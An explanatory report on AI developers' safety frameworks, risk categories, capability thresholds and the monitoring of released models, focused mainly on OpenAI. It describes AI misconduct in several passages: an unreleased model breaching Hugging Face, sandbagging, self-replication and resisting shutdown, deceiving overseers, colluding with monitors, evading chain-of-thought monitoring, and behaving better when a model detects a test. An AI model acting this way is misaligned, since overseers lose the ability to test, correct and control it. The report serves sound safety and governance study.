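# Risk categories in AI developers' safety frameworks and the monitoring of released models

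## What safety frameworks, risk categories and monitoring are

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out the severe risks it tests its strongest models for and what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to pose them. The policy divides those risks into categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and the developer rates each major new model in each category before release. Post-deployment monitoring covers whatever the developer or anyone else measures once the model is in use.

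Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. Two years later, twelve companies had safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document explaining how its existing practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

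### Frontier models and the forms of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering chemistry questions, where older systems did one. The report also distinguishes models from systems. A model such as GPT-5 is a program that turns inputs into outputs, while a system such as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. These may include filters that block harmful requests and answers. A developer can therefore test a model with the filters off and later observe a system with them on, in which case the two sets of results describe different things.

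How people reach a frontier model affects what anyone can observe about its use. In a chat product, the developer runs the whole service and can see the account and the conversation. Through a programming interface (API), another company's software sends requests to the model, and the developer may know little about the people using that software or what they want the answers for. An agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, so monitoring can cover its actions as well as its text.

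Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to monitor. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that people use the model outside any monitored environment.

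Developers also use models internally, out of public view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Some of the monitoring discussed below starts well before launch.

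### Capability, propensity, uplift, safeguard and harm

Discussions of AI risk often run these five ideas together, so it helps to pull them apart on something familiar.

A locksmith's capability might be that he can open any front door on the street in under a minute. His propensity is what he tends to do when nobody asks him for anything, such as go home. If he also teaches an evening class, the uplift a burglar gets from it is how much better the burglar breaks in afterwards than he would have with a crowbar and some online videos. If the videos are good, the uplift is small, however skilled the teacher is. Asking for proof of address before opening a door is a safeguard. A realised harm is a burglary that has taken place.

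Any of these can be high while the others are low. The street might have the best locksmith in the country and no burglaries, or a burglary every week, each through an open window. The police would learn very little about the locksmith's skill by counting burglaries, and they could not work out how many burglaries to expect by testing his skill.

Bengio and colleagues define a capability as a task that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform it, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because the public also uses models in conditions that tests don't cover. They define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and with a baseline, such as ordinary internet access. A safeguard is a measure intended to prevent harm, whether or not it works.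 Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a risk can be large before any harm has occurred.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These developers treated possible uplift as enough reason to add safeguards, without requiring an actual or attempted attack.

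### What a safety framework does, in order

The sequence is easiest to follow in one company's document and one category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, takes biological and chemical weapons through these steps:

1. OpenAI names the category and writes a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm. "Severe" sets a high bar: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Areas that meet five criteria become Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every covered release. There are three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
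2. It sets capability thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help towards creating a *known* biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human.
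3. It tests the model. Automated tests come with a score, fixed in advance, at which OpenAI suspects that the model has reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives" can add expert testers or laboratory studies. The tested version almost never refuses, because the aim is to find out what a determined adversary could extract.
4. It rates the model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The scores inform the decision without settling it, and the panel can ask for more research.
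5. It adds safeguards. Staff list the ways in which the harm could come about in the planned release, match safeguards to each, and choose a measure of how well each safeguard works. A Safeguards Report records all this, along with the risk that remains.
6. It decides on release. The panel can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision and a committee of the board oversees it.

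Bengio and colleagues call arrangements like this if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated capability, then the developer applies stated protections. The sequence can also start again for a released model. If OpenAI lets customers retrain an existing model or publishes its weights, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, the new release counts as a covered deployment.

Other companies' policies share much, but not all, of this design. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds measures to protect deployed models in all twelve policies, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven commit the company to full elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do during a test. When two developers both report that a model is below their threshold, one may therefore have tested less thoroughly than the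 other.

For example, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model built to find and exploit security flaws in November 2026. It rated the model Critical, up from High for the previous one, and gave access only to a small group of vetted customers doing authorised security work. The evidence released at launch was about the model's capability. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity.

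The April 2025 text does not cover a release like this in any detail. Under it, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The 2025 version is still the clearest public statement of how the sequence works, but it is a poor guide to what a Critical rating requires today.

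### Monitoring after release

The most careful definition of monitoring comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines post-deployment as "the period after an AI system is put into at least partial working operation". It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", potentially continuous, and gives examples that include tracking, evaluation and information gathering. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include both a classifier (a model that labels requests or answers) running on every message and a single field study in a hospital. Employees' use of an unreleased model for daily work arguably falls within it too.

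Rao and colleagues give two main reasons for measuring again, after release, what a developer has already tested. The same input can produce different outputs, and controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real use. The new measurements show whether an expected risk is materialising and can improve the next round of tests.

The definition leaves open what to point the instruments at. There are three candidates, and they call for different evidence.

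In one kind of monitoring, the developer looks for user accounts whose requests suggest a harmful purpose, then blocks, investigates or bans them. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes this as a safeguard at step five. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, automated and human monitors should catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. So before release, a developer may have to argue that its monitoring will work, without any real use of the new model to test it on.

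Developers also monitor the model's own behaviour, because a model can do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI keeps a separate list of safeguards for that case, including AI and human oversight of what the model does. The need became clear in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had no customers, so looking for malicious ones would not have helped. OpenAI now says that it monitors its frontier models across most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. How well this works depends partly on whether a model that intends to cheat writes that intention in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it generates before an answer. If it doesn't, a monitor can detect the cheating only from the model's actions.

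The last is effects in the world, such as fraud victims, compromised networks or a cluster of unexplained illness. Most of this evidence lies outside the developer's records and reaches the developer through police, researchers, journalists or public incident databases, such as those of the OECD and the Partnership on AI. The evidence is patchy. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each database applies its own criteria, and one of their workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Rao and colleagues limit their scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. Bengio and colleagues use the term "ecosystem monitoring" for the wider study of real-world uses and impacts. The wider scope is the relevant one for severe risks, because thousands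 of deaths would not show up as a software fault.

Whether a developer can monitor a model's users, the model itself or its effects depends on how the model is released. With a chat product, the developer can monitor the users and the model, and learn of some effects. With an API, its view of users depends on the company that offers the model to them. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research which found that developers do not know how their models are used unless that company monitors the use, or hears about it from its customers, and passes the information on. With downloaded weights, the developer can observe only the effects, and someone still has to trace them back to the model.

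### From deciding on a release to watching its use

Developers drew up their risk categories to decide whether to release a model. After release, they need monitoring to find out other things, such as who is misusing the model, what it is doing without being asked, and whether anyone has been hurt. Can they also use these categories to organise that monitoring?

There is a reasonable case for using risk categories to guide the monitoring of released models. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI planned "evaluations and other monitoring solutions" along its risk categories. A threat model describes steps that could lead to harm, and a monitor can look for people taking them. Developers also need some check on their risk ratings. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, so a rating can be too low on the day of release, and observing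 how the model is used is one way to find out.

The thresholds refer to things that nobody observes directly. The High threshold in biology compares a novice using the model with the same novice using the tools of 2021, and conversation logs contain no record of the second case. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that some of its safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms that have never occurred. In such a category, a year without incidents could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model was less useful to an attacker than the tests implied, or that nobody tried.

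Developers can also monitor for a risk that is not a category in their framework. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, so it no longer rates persuasion before a release under that policy. It continued to investigate influence operations that used its products.

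## How developers choose and define risk categories

OpenAI's framework has five criteria for a Tracked Category, based in part on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria. A risk that does not meet them has no threshold of its own, so it cannot delay a release by itself.

### The five criteria

1. Plausible: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm, with frontier AI opening the path.
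2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm that meets the framework's bar for "severe".
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy can stop it from following.

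OpenAI's fourth criterion requires an outcome to be new compared with what was possible in 2021. OpenAI defines an outcome by its scale, its cost and the kind of attacker, as well as by the damage. If a novice used a model to make and release a known pathogen, the attack would therefore count as new, even though states ran biological weapons programmes long before AI, because only an attacker with something like a state laboratory could have done it in 2021. The fixed baseline also helps OpenAI detect gradual increases in danger. If it compared each model with the previous one, the danger could grow a little with every release without any single release looking like much of a change.

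The fifth criterion excludes harms that build up over years and that people can act against along the way, even if the total damage would be enormous. AI self-improvement fits the criteria most loosely of the three Tracked Categories. It meets the fifth because its harms could be "irremediable". Faster AI research would not kill anyone immediately, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities would then emerge faster than it could find them through oversight, and that it might not be able to recover.

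"Measurable" refers to tests of what the model can do. None of the five criteria concerns whether anyone could see the misuse once people are using the model, so a risk can qualify even if its misuse would be nearly invisible. Conversely, persuasion failed the criteria, although OpenAI does find influence operations among its users.

### Working nuclear weapons through the criteria

In 2023 OpenAI grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons in one risk category. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second list, the Research Categories. OpenAI explained the move in one paragraph without going through the five criteria individually, but its reasons fit them quite well.

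The harm from nuclear weapons is severe and instantaneous. The risk also seems net new in OpenAI's sense, because no terrorist group had built a working bomb with the tools available in 2021.

Plausibility is harder to judge. Much of the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb is physical. OpenAI lists fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics as obstacles, and a group with a perfect explanation of weapon design would still lack the fissile material. A model might instead help someone speed up a weapons programme while keeping it hidden, which OpenAI's definition of the category allows for. There may therefore be a way for a model to contribute to nuclear harm, but nobody has described it well in public.

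Nuclear weapons clearly fail the measurability criterion. Basic design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. If OpenAI wrote a test from public sources, it would measure whether the model knows things that anyone can look up. Testing for the classified expertise would require questions and answers that only people with security clearances can write. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

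The decision therefore depended on who was doing the testing, not on the size of the danger. A government laboratory with the right clearances could apply the same criteria and reach a different answer. OpenAI still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about nuclear weapons, tests how well its models refuse them, and plans to consult US national security officials. But its framework has no threshold for nuclear capability, so it doesn't specify in advance what OpenAI must do if a model reaches a given level.

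### Tracked and Research Categories

Some Research Categories, like nuclear weapons, need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others could defeat OpenAI's other safeguards, though they would not cause severe harm directly. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would under real conditions. A model that sandbagged well could get a low rating in every Tracked Category.

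The remaining three concern what a model might do on its own:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers surviving, copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and colluding with the models that monitor it.

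OpenAI promises much less for a Research Category than for a Tracked one. It commits only to developing threat models, improving the science of measurement and sharing summaries where feasible. It also lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI would look for a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. If a model rated High in any Tracked Category can undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold despite that ability. OpenAI can also make a Research Category a Tracked one later, as it expects to do with autonomous replication if the threat becomes clear enough.

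The two lists are harder to separate when a model has abilities from both. In its entry on cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which could leave OpenAI unable to track the other risks. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like an early case of this combination, and OpenAI had thresholds for only one of the two abilities.

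### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, this is roughly the difference between helping more people make known weapons and helping someone make a new one.

A model rated High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, but a model rated Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is because a Critical model may be dangerous before any customer uses it.

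In OpenAI's AI self-improvement category, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of it. The leading indicator is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI can test for the first, but it can confirm the second only after months of faster progress. Both would show up in OpenAI's own research, so monitoring customers would do little to detect them.

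The safeguards OpenAI requires at the High threshold differ by category. In biology it requires protection against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own, before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement it requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, singles out the cyber threshold as a worry partly for this reason. It credits OpenAI with a more sensible structure and with covering misalignment during internal use. Its main complaint is that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, because OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk but decides for itself how sure it needs to be.

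OpenAI assigns a model to a higher risk level if it cannot rule out the capabilities that define that level. In August 2026, it applied the Critical level to Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A lower rating therefore requires evidence that a model lacks such capabilities. As models outgrow the tests that could provide this evidence, more of them will receive the higher rating by default.

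### From the 2023 list to the version in force

The beta version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI later revised these categories, leaving only cybersecurity intact. It kept biological and chemical threats as a Tracked Category and moved radiological and nuclear threats to research. It split model autonomy into self-improvement, which it tracks, and long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which it researches. It removed persuasion from the framework.

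OpenAI also dropped the levels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. A move from low to medium had been a public sign that a risk was growing, but now models well below High and just below it are classified the same way. OpenAI still publishes test results for each Tracked Category, but readers have to interpret the scores themselves.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is probably still in force. OpenAI promised a rewrite in August 2026, which is meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). No successor seems to have appeared. In early November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page covered a tool for stopping AI workloads, the release of GPT-6 Cyber and protections for teenagers. In the April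 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. If there was no update, OpenAI released a model rated Critical under that version.

### A second list, written for the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document of May 2026 on Californian and European rules, has a list of its own. It does not replace the older document, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new list has four categories:

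- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- CBRN means enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting human behaviour, for instance through election interference.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

So persuasion was back, under another name, thirteen months after OpenAI had taken it out, and nuclear weapons had rejoined the biological ones.

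OpenAI divides every category except manipulation into three tiers. It regards its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing before release. Nuclear weapons belong to a category with tiers, but Tiers 2 and 3 of that category describe only biological and chemical threats. For biology and cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

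Loss of control is the main addition. A Tier 2 model has about as much impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model outperforms the leading experts, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, but it has now written levels for abilities it had previously left among its Research Categories.

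### An attack that kills 200 people

The two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. The second includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

An attack that killed 200 people, gravely injured another 300 and caused $5 billion in damage would exceed the newer document's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It would not meet the thresholds in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which are "thousands" of people killed or gravely injured and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If the same attack gravely injured 3,000 people, it would meet the older threshold too, because OpenAI counts grave injuries along with deaths. The older thresholds are at least 40 times higher for deaths and at least 200 times higher for economic damage.

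OpenAI uses the bar to choose categories, based on how bad the plausible outcomes in an area could be, rather than to sort individual events. A chemical attack that kills 200 people still falls in a Tracked Category, because the worst attacks of that kind could kill thousands. Safeguards against the larger attack will probably hinder the smaller one too. The difference between the two bars matters for a risk whose worst plausible case lies between them, such as a form of sabotage that could kill a few hundred people at most. OpenAI has no reason under the Preparedness Framework to track such a risk.

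The lower bar for harm did not bring lower capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, where the upper tiers are the old thresholds. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would apparently stay in Tier 1 if it was not capable enough for High.

### Other developers' lists

Other companies define their risk categories differently. The table compares OpenAI's two documents with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these policies often, so each row gives the version it describes. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI versions date from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

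| Developer and version | Categories | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers, none for manipulation |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage by a model; automated research and development | Separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons; one threshold for each other category |
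| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | "Critical capability levels", set separately for each risk |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate, high and critical |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, including biological, chemical and cyber; loss of control | No tiers; limits on benchmark results |

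Biological and chemical weapons are the only risk category that appears in every row of the table. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, the category in which OpenAI's models have received their most serious ratings. Google DeepMind sets a capability level for manipulation, whereas OpenAI judged in 2025 that persuasion did not belong in such a framework.

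The levels are harder to compare than the categories, and comparing "critical" ratings from two companies requires reading both definitions. At OpenAI, "critical" means a new kind of threat. At Meta, it means that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and at Google DeepMind, any threshold is a "critical capability level". xAI's limits for malicious use are based on the share of restricted requests that the model answers. This tests safeguards, so a model that is highly capable in biology could still pass by refusing those requests.

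### Limits on general capability

All these lists depend on developers knowing in advance which abilities could be dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a kind of limit that doesn't require this knowledge. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track general capability directly, by measuring how well a model predicts text.

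A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. To score it, the developer takes text that the model has not seen and looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

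Better predictions give a lower score. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity is e raised to this score, so GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

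Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would arrive at which score. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". This is a serious argument against relying on categories alone, because developers can't write a threat model for an ability nobody has thought of. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

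On 30 November OpenAI turned this into a broader principle. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the post calls for these limits to evolve over time, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Under the proposal, developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would centre on how well people can monitor the model. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

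OpenAI admits four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure of capability. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki's figures, for example, come from OpenAI's internal codebase. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which raised capabilities drastically without lowering perplexity. No one knows the lowest possible score, so a tiny improvement near that limit could hide a large jump in ability.

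The third weakness is the worst. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, models could have made most of that progress without reaching it. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful as one measure among several and wants other companies to publish theirs. OpenAI proposes using it only in combination with other evaluations.

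OpenAI already uses a cruder limit internally, based on general capability. Since August 2026, it has required its new monitoring system for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of the model's rating in biology or cybersecurity. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. A model's risk category can then extend the monitoring further. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools.

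A limit based on a general measure, such as a perplexity score, could not replace risk categories in monitoring customers' use of a model. A developer may use the score to decide when to stop and build better monitors, but the score does not specify what those monitors should detect. Someone still has to decide which subjects, such as growing pathogens, need closer attention.

### Few categories or many

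The main reasons to keep a list of severe risks short are the work each category requires and the credibility of the ratings. For each Tracked Category, OpenAI has to maintain a threat model, test every covered release and prepare safeguards before it needs them. It says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A short list also makes it more believable that a rating could stop a release. A company might well hold back a model that could help start a pandemic. With forty categories, at least one would be in doubt at every launch, and staff would soon get used to launching anyway. Requiring risks to be measurable is sensible for the same reason, since a rating that nobody can support with evidence is not much use when people disagree about whether to release a model.

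However, the criteria favour risks that a company can test for over risks that are severe but hard to test, as the nuclear case shows. They also leave out slow harms and a wide range of harms below the threshold of "thousands". A list of separate abilities handles combinations poorly, and it cannot include abilities that nobody expects. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that OpenAI restored nuclear weapons and manipulation in its second document, written for regulators, a year after removing them under its own criteria.

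The objections to the short list are much stronger when it guides monitoring than when it gates releases. Adding a category to the release gate means new tests, new thresholds and another possible reason to delay every launch. Investigators need some staff time and computing power to look for another kind of misuse, but they can start before anyone has agreed on a threshold. A developer can reasonably use three categories for release decisions and a dozen for monitoring. OpenAI already monitors for manipulation without defining tiers for it.

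## What tests before release measure, and how far they predict use

A risk category can hold up a release only if the developer can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The thresholds describe events, such as a novice making a known pathogen, and nobody can stage most of these events. Developers therefore test something easier to arrange and infer the rest. They also have to infer what will happen over billions of requests from a few thousand test requests.

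### How OpenAI reaches a rating

OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations", and each has a preset score called an "indicative threshold". For the biology tests, experts write questions on five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests measure whether the model can use tools itself, such as by ordering precursor materials online.

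If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. Otherwise it can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. Deep dives can include tests by outside organisations and red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model behave dangerously. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that realistic tests are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests for routine releases and uses periodic deep dives to check that the automated scores still track the ability they are meant to indicate.

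The panel also weighs how sound the tests were. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly combines "early-warning evaluations" with a broader assessment of the model's capabilities and of whether the risk is acceptable. Some judgement is unavoidable, but it makes a rating hard for outsiders to check. How strict a threshold is in practice also depends on the test used to apply it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for including almost nothing about the tests, which leaves readers to look for them in system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

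### Precautionary ratings

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI acknowledges that a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has.

Question-and-answer tests give stronger evidence that a model can't help with a dangerous task than that it can. A model that cannot answer questions about growing bacteria is unlikely to coach a novice through the work, but one that answers them all might still be little help when the novice's culture dies and the novice can't describe what went wrong.

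A high score therefore often leaves a developer unsure whether a model has reached a higher risk level, so OpenAI assigns that level when it cannot rule it out. The precautionary rating it announced for Astra on 7 August was based on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and believed that the model met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

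In this case, caution led to 25 days of extra protection for a model that turned out to need it. Precautions will not always prove necessary, and they are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Precautionary ratings also make a label ambiguous. In August, "Critical" meant that OpenAI lacked evidence against the capability, and in September it meant that OpenAI had evidence for it, so anyone comparing ratings needs to know which meaning a developer intends.

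A low score is good evidence that a model is below a threshold only if the testers drew out its full capability. Because its test results are only a lower bound on capability, OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins", but it does not say how large they are.

### Where testing and use differ

Test results can differ from what happens in real use for at least six reasons. Some make a model look more dangerous than it will be in practice and others make it look safer, so no single correction can turn a test score into a forecast of real use.

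OpenAI removes almost all refusals from the model it tests, and runs it at its most capable settings with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The released model refuses dangerous requests, so the test score is deliberately higher than an ordinary user's experience would suggest. The gap depends on how reliably the released model refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same harmful requests and found that a model occasionally gave useful instructions for some requests it usually refused, so a user who keeps asking may eventually get them.

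Elicitation also improves after release, so an earlier test can make a model look safer than it is. Users find better prompts, and companies build better tools around the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker scaffolding than it will later have in use. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in 2025 from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. A test that uses little computing power could therefore miss an ability that a customer using more finds later.

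The tests are also proxies for real tasks. Ziosi and colleagues observe that real tasks often have fuzzy goals and results that are hard to measure, whereas a test needs an answer that someone can mark. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the results. Once a model gets almost everything right, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model slightly better than the hardest question requires from one far better. The randomised laboratory trial with novices and the simulated networks that later sections cover imitate real tasks more closely, but they cost more and still leave out parts of a real attack.

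Models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

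Williams and colleagues also searched the model's chain of thought for signs that it detected tests while taking them, not just when asked. In tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They found no such reasoning in the capability tests. Test awareness therefore looks like a bigger problem for tests of propensity, where a model that detects the test may behave better than usual. It would make capability tests less reliable mainly if the model deliberately underperformed.

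Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The drop could mean that the training made o3 more honest, but OpenAI warns that it may also reflect a better ability to recognise tests.

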